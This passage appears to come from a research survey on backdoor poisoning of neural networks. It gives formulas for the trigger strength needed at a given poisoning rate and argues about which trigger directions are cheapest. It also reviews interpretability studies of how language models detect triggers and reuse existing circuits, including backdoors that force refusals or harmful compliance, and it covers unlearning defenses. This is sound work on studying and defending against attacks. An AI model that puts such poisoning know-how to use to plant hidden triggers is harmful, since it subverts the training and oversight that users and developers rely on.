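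If the features are fixed, Seddik and Seddik set $\beta$ to zero, which leaves the linear classifier. For small $\pi$, the calculation then has three steps:

1. The poisoned examples have the label $-1$ and lie $\alpha T$ away from the clean data, so training gives the model a negative weight in the trigger's direction, of a size proportional to $\pi\alpha T$.
2. The trigger moves a test input by $\alpha T$ in the same direction. It therefore changes the score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2T^2$.
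3. Keeping this effect constant as $\pi$ falls requires $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$.

With feature learning, $u$ points toward the trigger, after an adjustment for $\Sigma$:

1. On clean inputs, $(u^\top x)^2$ is about 1 on average. On poisoned inputs it is about $\alpha^2T^2$, so it works as a trigger detector.
2. Training gives this detector a weight of
$$\beta\approx-\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,\alpha^2T^2$$
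3. On a triggered test input, the detector changes the score by $\frac{\beta}{2}(\alpha T)^2$, which is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4T^4$.
4. Keeping this effect constant requires only $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$.

Without poisoned examples, $\beta$ is zero, so the poisoned examples create the detector. The trigger's strength enters four times, twice through the size of the detector's weight and twice through the detector's response to the test input. In Li and Liu's convolutional network, the strength at which the trigger and the ordinary features take equally long to learn scales as the power $-1/3$, which lies between these two results.

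### The required strength in numbers

When poisoned examples are very rare, the attack success rates with fixed features and with feature learning are

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^2T^2}{\pi\alpha^2T^2+2}\right), \qquad \Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^4T^4}{\pi\alpha^4T^4+4}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. To find the strength needed for a success rate $a$, first calculate

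$$\kappa=\frac{S\,(S+\Phi^{-1}(a))}{1+2S^2}$$

The required strengths are then

$$\alpha_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4}$$

Take $S=1.5$, $T=1$ and a success rate of 90%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, $\kappa$ is $1.5\times2.78/5.5$, or about 0.76. This makes $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ about 6.3 and $4\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ about 12.6. At $\pi=1\%$, the strengths are $\sqrt{6.3/0.01}\approx25$ and $(12.6/0.01)^{1/4}\approx6$. The same calculation at 0.01% completes the table:

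| Poisoned share of the class | Strength with fixed features | Strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

Making the poisoned examples a hundred times rarer multiplies the required trigger strength by 10 with fixed features and by about 3.2 with feature learning. At $\pi=1\%$, the limiting formula somewhat underestimates the required strength with feature learning, which is nearly 8 under the exact equations. The other three figures change very little.

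Clean accuracy is $\Phi(1.5)$, or about 93%, in all four cases. Poisoning makes the model slightly more accurate on one class and less accurate on the other, and for small $\pi$ these effects cancel in the average. With very rare poison, the highest success rate an attacker can reach is $\Phi((1+S^2)/S)$, or 98.5% in this example. Feature learning does not raise this limit, but it lets an attacker approach it with a weaker trigger.

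### Tests of the two laws

Seddik and Seddik trained the same network in a lazy regime and in a feature-learning regime, on artificial data and three image datasets. At every poisoning rate they tried, a weaker trigger was enough to reach 60% and 90% attack success in the feature-learning regime than in the lazy one.

They tested the powers with the linear model and the quadratic neuron. They took only the averages and covariances from pairs of image classes, such as ships and birds, and drew 10,000 artificial training examples with the same statistics. They searched for the required trigger strength at values of $\pi$ between 1% and 36%. The fitted powers were about $-1/2$ and $-1/4$. This confirms the formulas for data that follow a bell curve, but it is weaker evidence about real images or much rarer poison.

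They also report success rates for particular strengths. With $\pi=1\%$, these were as follows:

| Data | Trigger strength | Success, feature learning | Success, fixed features | Clean accuracy, feature learning | Clean accuracy, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1 | 97% | 15% | 97% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 95% | 7% | 97% | 94% |
| Artificial data | 1 | 8% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
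| Artificial data | 5 | 70% | 33% | 93% | 93% |

The difference in clean accuracy is largest on MNIST, although the theory predicts that both models will be equally accurate on clean inputs. Part of the gap in success rates may therefore come from the linear model being worse at the task in general. On the artificial data, which allow a fairer comparison, feature learning made no difference at strength 1 and roughly doubled the success rate at strength 5.

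The theory also assumes that $u$ already points toward the trigger. To test whether training finds this direction, Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ along with the other parameters at $\pi=10\%$. The learned direction had 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger at $\alpha T=4$ and 64% at $\alpha T=16$. Partial overlap can be enough, because the quadratic detector matters more than the linear weights once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 32% at $\pi=1\%$ and 10% at $\pi=0.01\%$. But they tested only $\pi=10\%$, and training on limited data might not find the direction when poisoned examples are rare.

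A linear classifier is also an imperfect stand-in for lazy training. Seddik and Seddik justify it by noting that a random, fixed direction hardly overlaps with the trigger. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the typical overlap is about 2% of the maximum. But a kernel method could use every product of two input numbers as a fixed feature. It could then represent the quadratic detector without learning any features, and with unlimited data it should need no stronger a trigger than the neuron that learns its feature. However, a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million such products, so a realistic training set would be too small to pick out the right combination reliably. On this reading, feature learning helps the attacker mainly by finding one useful detector among a vast number of possible ones.

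### Triggers that are stronger in training than in use

These formulas assume that the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time. Attackers can choose any strength for the poisoned examples, but they may not be able to match it at test time, since a sticker on a real stop sign has to stay small. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, by D.G.M. Flynn and colleagues (May 2026), therefore holds the test trigger fixed and varies only the training trigger. The attack then works best at a certain training strength and gets worse beyond it, while clean accuracy keeps rising.

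Flynn and colleagues studied linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, trained on bell-shaped data in which the number of examples is of the same order as the number of dimensions. For the squared loss, the model's weight in the trigger's direction is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and do not depend on $\alpha$. This weight peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$. With a weak training trigger, the model has little reason to use the trigger's direction. With a very strong one, a tiny weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and such a weight hardly responds to a weaker trigger at test time.

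The effect on a triggered input is the weight multiplied by the strength of the test trigger. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, this is

$$\alpha\,h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha^2}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

which rises steadily toward a ceiling of $A/C$. The two 2026 papers therefore do not contradict each other.

The simplified calculation for regularized models shows the same pattern. With 1% of the examples poisoned and $\lambda=0.05$, the model's response, as a share of what the attacker needs, is:

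| Strength in training | Response to a test trigger of strength 1 | Response to a test trigger of the same strength as in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2.2 | 22% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 95% |

In Flynn and colleagues' model, raising the poisoning rate increases the weight in the trigger's direction if the training trigger is weak, but can reduce it if the trigger is strong, so adding poisoned examples does not always help the attack.

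Clean accuracy rises with training strength because a weakly triggered example looks almost like an ordinary example with the wrong label. To fit it, the model has to weaken its response to the real difference between the classes. A strong trigger lets the model fit the poisoned examples separately. The gain also depends on limited data, which leaves random noise in the weights. A weaker response to the real difference makes this noise relatively larger. In a calculation based on CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles, the noise accounted for about 20% of the variance in the model's scores. With unlimited data, a weaker response would matter little, because a linear classifier's answers depend only on the direction of its weights. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, which helps explain why clean accuracy stays nearly constant in their formulas.

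Flynn and colleagues found the same two patterns in an 18-layer network trained on the two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues also found higher clean accuracy with a stronger trigger in their earlier patch experiment.

### The cheapest direction for a trigger

The 2026 papers appear to disagree about which directions favor the attacker. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a trigger needs more strength along a direction in which the data vary a lot, although their text mistakenly says it needs less. If the trigger's direction is a principal axis of $\Sigma$ and the data have variance $s^2$ along it, then $T=1/s$. Compared with a variance of 1, a variance of 4 gives $T=0.5$ and doubles the required strength, while a variance of 0.25 gives $T=2$ and halves it.

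Flynn and colleagues prove for the squared loss that the direction of least variance is the best one for the attacker. Their result depends on the quantity

$$v^\top(\lambda I+\tau C)^{-1}v$$

where $C$ is now the covariance of the data, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $\tau$ is a positive number that does not depend on the trigger. A higher value gives the model a larger weight in the trigger's direction. Without the penalty, this quantity is just $T^2$ divided by $\tau$, so the two theories agree about direction. Wang and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2023.

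The mistake leaves the powers $-1/2$ and $-1/4$ unchanged, since $T$ divides the required strength in both cases, but it changes how the experiments should be interpreted. Seddik and Seddik placed their triggers along the direction of greatest variance to simulate a stealthy attacker. Under their own formula, that direction requires the strongest trigger, so an attacker who chose a better one would need less strength than they measured.

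### Why this does not give a constant count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents a language model needs stays nearly constant. The connection is looser than that. Solving the feature-learning formula for the poisoned share gives

$$\pi=\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,(\alpha T)^4}$$

which does not depend on the size of the training set. An attacker who keeps the same trigger therefore always has to poison the same share of the data. In the worked example, a trigger of strength 19 requires about 100 poisoned examples in a class of a million and about 10,000 in a class of 100 million. The same is true with fixed features, although the required share is larger.

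To keep the number of poisoned examples constant as the dataset grows, the attacker would have to strengthen the trigger. In the main pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. The required strength would therefore grow by a factor of 4.7 with fixed features and 2.2 with feature learning. Even with feature learning, the largest model should need a stronger trigger, but in the experiments the same phrase worked at every model size. The law could still fit these results if larger models represented the phrase about twice as distinctly, which would raise $T$ instead of $\alpha$.

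*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* includes a special case in which clean data do not vary along the trigger's direction. This assumption leads more directly to the result that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, whatever the size of the dataset. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean inputs do vary along that direction, so any response to it adds errors on clean examples. As the dataset grows, these errors accumulate and outweigh a fixed number of poisoned examples.

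Feature learning might help create an unused direction inside a network. A language model could learn a feature that responds to a rare phrase and is almost inactive on all other text, even if the phrase's individual words are common. The quadratic neuron cannot do this, because its feature always varies on clean inputs.

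## How language models recognize a trigger internally, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can read and change every number that an open language model computes, so they can check whether it learns a feature that responds only to a rare phrase. Since 2023 they have used this method to trace how a trigger changes a model's output. In the best-studied models, a few early layers detect the trigger, while the triggered output seems to come largely from parts of the model that are also used for normal behavior. If so, poisoned examples do not have to teach the behavior itself, which could help explain why a few are enough.

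### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If $h_i^t$ is the list for token $t$ after layer $i$, then

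$$h_i^t = h_{i-1}^t + \sum_j a_{ij}^t + m_i^t$$

where $a_{ij}^t$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer and $m_i^t$ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to compute a score for every possible next token.

Only attention heads can move information between tokens, so they have to carry a trigger's effect to the position where the model predicts the next word. Because the model adds the heads' outputs together, researchers can replace one output and leave the rest as they are.

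### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a single component contributes to a behavior. For a backdoor, it takes three runs of the model:

1. In the triggered run, the input contains the trigger, and the researchers save the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the trigger with random noise or other words, so the backdoor stays off.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that one component produces the output saved from the triggered run.

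Suppose a trigger makes a model switch from English to French. Let $D$ be the average score of some common French tokens minus the average score of some common English ones. The component's contribution is then

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 5.5 in the triggered run and −0.9 in the corrupted run, and patching one MLP raises it from −0.9 to 3.1, the patch recovers 4.0 of the 6.4-point difference, or 62.5% of the effect.

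Ablation instead starts from the triggered run and replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as its average over ordinary inputs. This tests whether the behavior depends on the component, whereas patching tests whether the component can restore the behavior. The two results can disagree, for instance when another component can do the same job.

### Early layers in small models

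Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, began with three-layer toy models of 338,000 parameters. They trained these models on strings of words without grammar, in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. They then poisoned 3% of the data so that negative words followed one particular positive word, the trigger.

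After the trigger, 35% of the model's ten most likely next words were negative. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average reduced that share to zero. Activation patching was inconclusive, apparently because it disrupted such small models too much.

Lamparth and Reuel also froze parts of the models during poisoning. With the MLPs frozen, the models still learned a backdoor, but training took 50% longer and the effect was 60% smaller. The strongest backdoors formed when the MLPs could change, especially when the researchers trained only the embeddings and the first MLP. Training could therefore plant a backdoor by changing only how the model represented the trigger word in its early layers.

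The results were less clear in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. The backdoor was meant to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase, but it succeeded only 29% of the time. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the success rate to 13–19%, while ablating components after layer 8 had little effect. Yet freezing any one of the MLPs in layers 2, 13, 16 and 22 during poisoning lowered the rate to 12–14%. If only early MLPs could learn the backdoor, freezing the one in layer 22 should have made no difference. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that freezing a component changes what the rest of the model learns, so the backdoor may form elsewhere.

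### The Gaperon models

Much of the recent evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of open English and French language models with harmless backdoors that its developers planted for research. According to the technical report *Gaperon* (2025), the pretraining data included 25,600 English passages that switched to French after a phrase of three Latin words, and another 25,600 that switched to German after a different phrase. Both triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% in the two larger ones. Each trigger had about 100 times as many poisoned examples as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to plant a backdoor, so these models are useful for studying well-learned backdoors but don't establish the minimum number of examples needed.

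Three studies from 2026 traced these triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues) compared the attention heads that respond to a trigger with those that normally determine the output language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues) followed the French trigger from input to output. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues) split the models' internal representations into separate features and tested what each feature did.

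| Study | Parameters | Triggers | Main intervention result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | 1, 8 and 24 billion | French, German | Removing shared heads impaired German, but hardly affected French in the two larger models |
| Kulumba and colleagues | 8 billion | French | Corrupting the last token's representation at any layer removed the effect |
| Antoun and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | French, German | Removing a few features almost eliminated both switches in the larger model |

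Antoun and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on Apertus, a different family of open models. Its pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the model respond in German. The released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger, and the researchers suggest there were too few examples. This fits the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned documents failed, although the set-ups were different.

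### Detection in the first layers

Lasnier and colleagues compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length, using 1,000 English passages. Patching one layer and token at a time showed that the trigger's signal formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth, usually at the last token of the phrase. In the largest model it formed in the first four to seven layers, so detection may depend on the number of layers rather than the share of the model's depth. But in the smallest model, the German trigger's signal didn't reach the last token until around layer 12, well past the middle.

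Kulumba and colleagues examined this stage more closely in the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information about the trigger at its last token. No head contributed more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contributed 20% to 25%, so a defender would not have found a single head that detects the trigger.

The detector also responded to some variations of the phrase the developers had planted. The French trigger consists of three words of three tokens each. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. But when they kept the words whole and changed their order, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 70% of the time in the fifth, which reversed the phrase. Kulumba and colleagues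 infer that the model recognizes each word and then adds up the results, which gives the same total in any order. The poisoned passages used only one order, so they didn't teach the model to reject the others.

### Transport through the middle layers

After layer 7, the French signal stayed at the trigger's last token. Corrupting the residual stream at that token in any single later layer removed about 95% or more of the effect, so the signal had no effective route through other tokens. But this also corrupted all other information at that token, and the resulting text was sometimes nonsense.

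Kulumba and colleagues then tested whether the signal resembled ordinary French as it passed through the layers. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to distinguish French sentences from English ones. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified text with the trigger as English through most of the middle layers, although the signal was already present, and as French again only at the end. They conclude that the signal takes a "latent detour" through directions that the model's normal representation of language does not use.

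This conclusion is less certain than the patching results. The researchers note that beyond layer 5 the direction separating French from English varied from one sentence pair to the next, so there was no stable direction for the signal to differ from. The probes were also trained on only 30 sentence pairs. They may have learned to recognize text that is already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is still in English and Latin at that point. A model may represent being about to write French differently from having just read it.

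Antoun and colleagues used a better comparison for this purpose, English prompts that ask for a translation into French or German. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and each $h_j$ is the strength of one feature, which is zero for most features on any given token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each token's list had 4,096 numbers, and the dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 directions. If the autoencoder describes a token as $b + 3d_7 + 0.5d_{12}$, researchers can remove feature 7 by deleting $3d_7$. They can also add a multiple of $d_7$ to the token lists of a different prompt to see what the feature does, which is called steering.

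The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. They found several that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the model's behavior. At layer 15, removing the best detectors from the outputs of the attention heads or the MLP lowered the rate of language switching by at most four percentage points. Removing features from the residual stream lowered it from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to zero for German. This difference makes sense if earlier layers have already detected the trigger, because the residual stream contains everything those layers have added, while the attention and MLP outputs contain only what layer 15 adds.

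Adding a feature linked to the French trigger made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. The same method failed completely for German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited German, which made up less than 1% of its training data. But when they trained autoencoders on text without triggers, one feature made the model continue 93% of English prompts in German. A single direction could therefore make the model produce German, and the features that detected the German trigger at layer 15 were probably not the ones that made it do so. In one of the best-performing autoencoders, a single feature was the top detector for both triggers, so it could not determine the output language on its own.

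These clear results came from autoencoders whose training data contained triggers in about 1% of examples, 50 times the usual share. At the usual share, removing features at layer 15 reduced switching by at most 38 percentage points for French and five for German. The extra examples may have helped the autoencoder learn a separate feature for the trigger. The researchers could not get reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model.

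### Output through existing language components

To find the heads that normally determine the output language, Lasnier and colleagues left out the triggers and compared English passages with their translations. They then took the ten most influential heads for each language and the ten most influential for each trigger, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two sets. For two sets of ten with $s$ heads in common, it is

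$$J = \frac{s}{20-s}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, or three to six shared heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, the trigger and the language shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, relied on many of the same heads, so poisoning did not create those heads.

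Part of this overlap follows from the method. Both experiments measured how likely the model was to produce the first word of a French or German continuation, so a head that directly promotes French words should score highly in both. The heads with the clearest overlap for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32. The result is good evidence that the model reuses existing parts to produce the triggered output, but little evidence about how it detects the trigger.

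Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models saw so much French in training that they learned several ways to produce it. The experiment therefore does not show that the French trigger needs the shared heads.

Two other results suggest that the model's last layers produce French as they ordinarily would. Kulumba and colleagues found that the MLP in the last layer contributed about 62% of the French trigger's effect. After that MLP, Antoun and colleagues found candidate features that mostly promoted common French words. The best candidate was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from triggered prompts. Removing the candidate features did not stop the switch to French. After the last MLP,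 the model's state was apparently much the same as for any French text.

### Whether the studies conflict

One study finds that triggers reuse the model's language components, while another finds a signal that language probes miss. Both can be right because they describe different stages. Early heads detect the phrase, the residual stream carries a signal that the probes don't classify as French, and late components turn that signal into French words. Kulumba and colleagues regard their last-layer results as confirming those of Lasnier and colleagues.

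The studies agree less on which late components matter most. Lasnier and colleagues emphasize attention heads in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the last MLP and a further 22%, with a large margin of error, to attention in layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues also found one head in layer 17 that responded to both triggers. Differences in method may explain the remaining disagreement, since one study replaced the trigger with fake Latin phrases and the other mostly with noise, and they measured the switch to French differently. All three studies come from the same research group and use the same family of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

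### Why reuse would make a backdoor easy to learn

If a model can already write French, a backdoor only has to connect a detector for the trigger to whatever turns French on. The way gradient descent changes weights suggests why this would be quick. Suppose a layer turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

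$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^\top$$

On another input $x'$, the layer's output changes by $-\eta\,(x\cdot x')\,g$. Each step on a poisoned example therefore trains the layer to shift its output toward $-g$ when the trigger's representation is present, with little effect on inputs that do not resemble $x$.

If the model already has a direction that turns French on, $-g$ points partly in that direction for every poisoned passage, whatever its topic. Suppose each step has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along the French direction and the rest in unrelated directions. After 100 steps, the French components add up to 50 and the rest to only about 9. A model that knew no French would lack this direction and would have to learn the language from the poisoned passages. In both cases, the model still has to form a detector for the trigger, like the quadratic detector in Seddik and Seddik's model.

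Lamparth and Reuel's toy models support this idea most directly. They could already continue text with negative words, and they learned strong backdoors while everything after the first MLP was frozen. Teaching the hidden command in *SilentCall* also took far more poisoned examples than teaching a switch between languages, which fits the idea, though those experiments differed in other ways.

### Other behaviors and model families

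In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for similar mechanisms in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the models with three kinds of backdoor. One made the model label world news as sports, another made it refuse harmless requests, and the third made it comply with harmful ones. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream detected the trigger with at least 90% accuracy from the first layer onward. A classifier trained on one layer also worked well on neighboring layers, and from about layer 17 onward the signal looked much the same in every layer.

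Ablating about 3% of the attention heads lowered the attack success rate by around 90%. The researchers also summed the average outputs of the most important heads to form a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector at a single point raised the success rate on ordinary inputs to nearly 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on triggered inputs to as little as 0.39%. The 0.39% figure does not mean that the model was working normally again, because if success means giving one fixed refusal, a model that refuses with different wording also counts as repaired.

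All three backdoors in this study used behavior the models probably already had, since chat models can refuse requests and a news classifier can output the label "sports". The backdoors therefore fit the reuse hypothesis, but the study did not test one whose behavior the model had to learn from scratch. Comparing the backdoor vector with the direction a model uses for ordinary refusals would show whether the two are the same.

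Other studies confirm that attention heads respond to triggers in many models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some heads in backdoored models attend unusually strongly to the trigger's tokens. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reported that certain heads show highly consistent attention patterns when a trigger is present. Neither result shows whether these heads also contribute to the model's normal behavior.

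### Unlearning one trigger and weakening others

If backdoors reuse the same internal parts, removing one might weaken others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, using eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Two switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two changed the text to capital or lowercase letters, and two produced a fixed sentence about the speaker's name. In the Gaperon models, the language-switching backdoors were the original ones.

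The researchers planted the other backdoors in 50 training steps. Each batch held 1,024 texts, about 1% of them poisoned for each backdoor, so the models saw roughly 500 poisoned examples per backdoor. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 more steps on data in which about 1% of the texts contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on ordinary text alone did not suppress it. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language-switching backdoor also removed the other, and removing the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had planted much later, weakened both.

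Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore phrases made of three rare words, since all the triggers had that form. But the backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence used the same kind of trigger, and they mostly survived when the others were removed. This suggests that whether a backdoor survives depends on what the trigger makes the model do as well as how the model detects it. The researchers propose that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism.

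Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed every attention head and MLP on triggered text. Removing one backdoor usually suppressed another when it changed each component about as much as removing the other backdoor did. In the Qwen and Llama models, the average rank correlation between the difference in these changes and the other backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95. Some correlation is unavoidable because the model processes triggered text differently once the trigger stops working, whatever caused it to stop. The similarity may therefore be a result of the suppression instead of its cause.

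In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors in models that already contained an unknown one. The representations of all three triggers moved close together in the last layer, and the unknown trigger began to produce the planted answer. Training the model to respond normally to the planted triggers then also removed the unknown backdoor. Average success rates fell from at least 95% to between 3% and 6% in versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the new answers overwriting the old ones, since triggers that lead to the same answer should have similar representations near the output. The triggers followed more complicated patterns in the middle layers, so the study gives little reason to think that they shared a detector.

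### How to test the reuse hypothesis

The hypothesis predicts that a model will need fewer poisoned examples for a behavior it already has than for an equally complex one it lacks. Gaperon's models were trained on far less German than French, but the results do not settle this because both triggers had the same large number of examples and both worked well in the end. A better test would keep the model, trigger and training procedure the same, vary the amount of the target language in the pretraining data, and find the smallest number of poisoned examples that works for each amount.

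Intermediate versions of a model could also be used to test whether reuse matters. If it does, versions from before the model could write German should need many more poisoned examples to learn to switch to German. The three versions of Pythia that Souly and colleagues compared all learned the switch quickly, but even the earliest may already have been good enough at German.

Researchers could also freeze the late layers of a large model during poisoning, as Lamparth and Reuel did with their toy models. If the model only has to learn a detector, it should still acquire the backdoor about as fast. The models studied by Bouger and colleagues also needed only about 500 examples to learn backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as one giving the model's name as Bob, which the models did not normally say. But they could already write short English sentences, so even this would count as reuse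 under a loose definition. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance which behaviors count as new.
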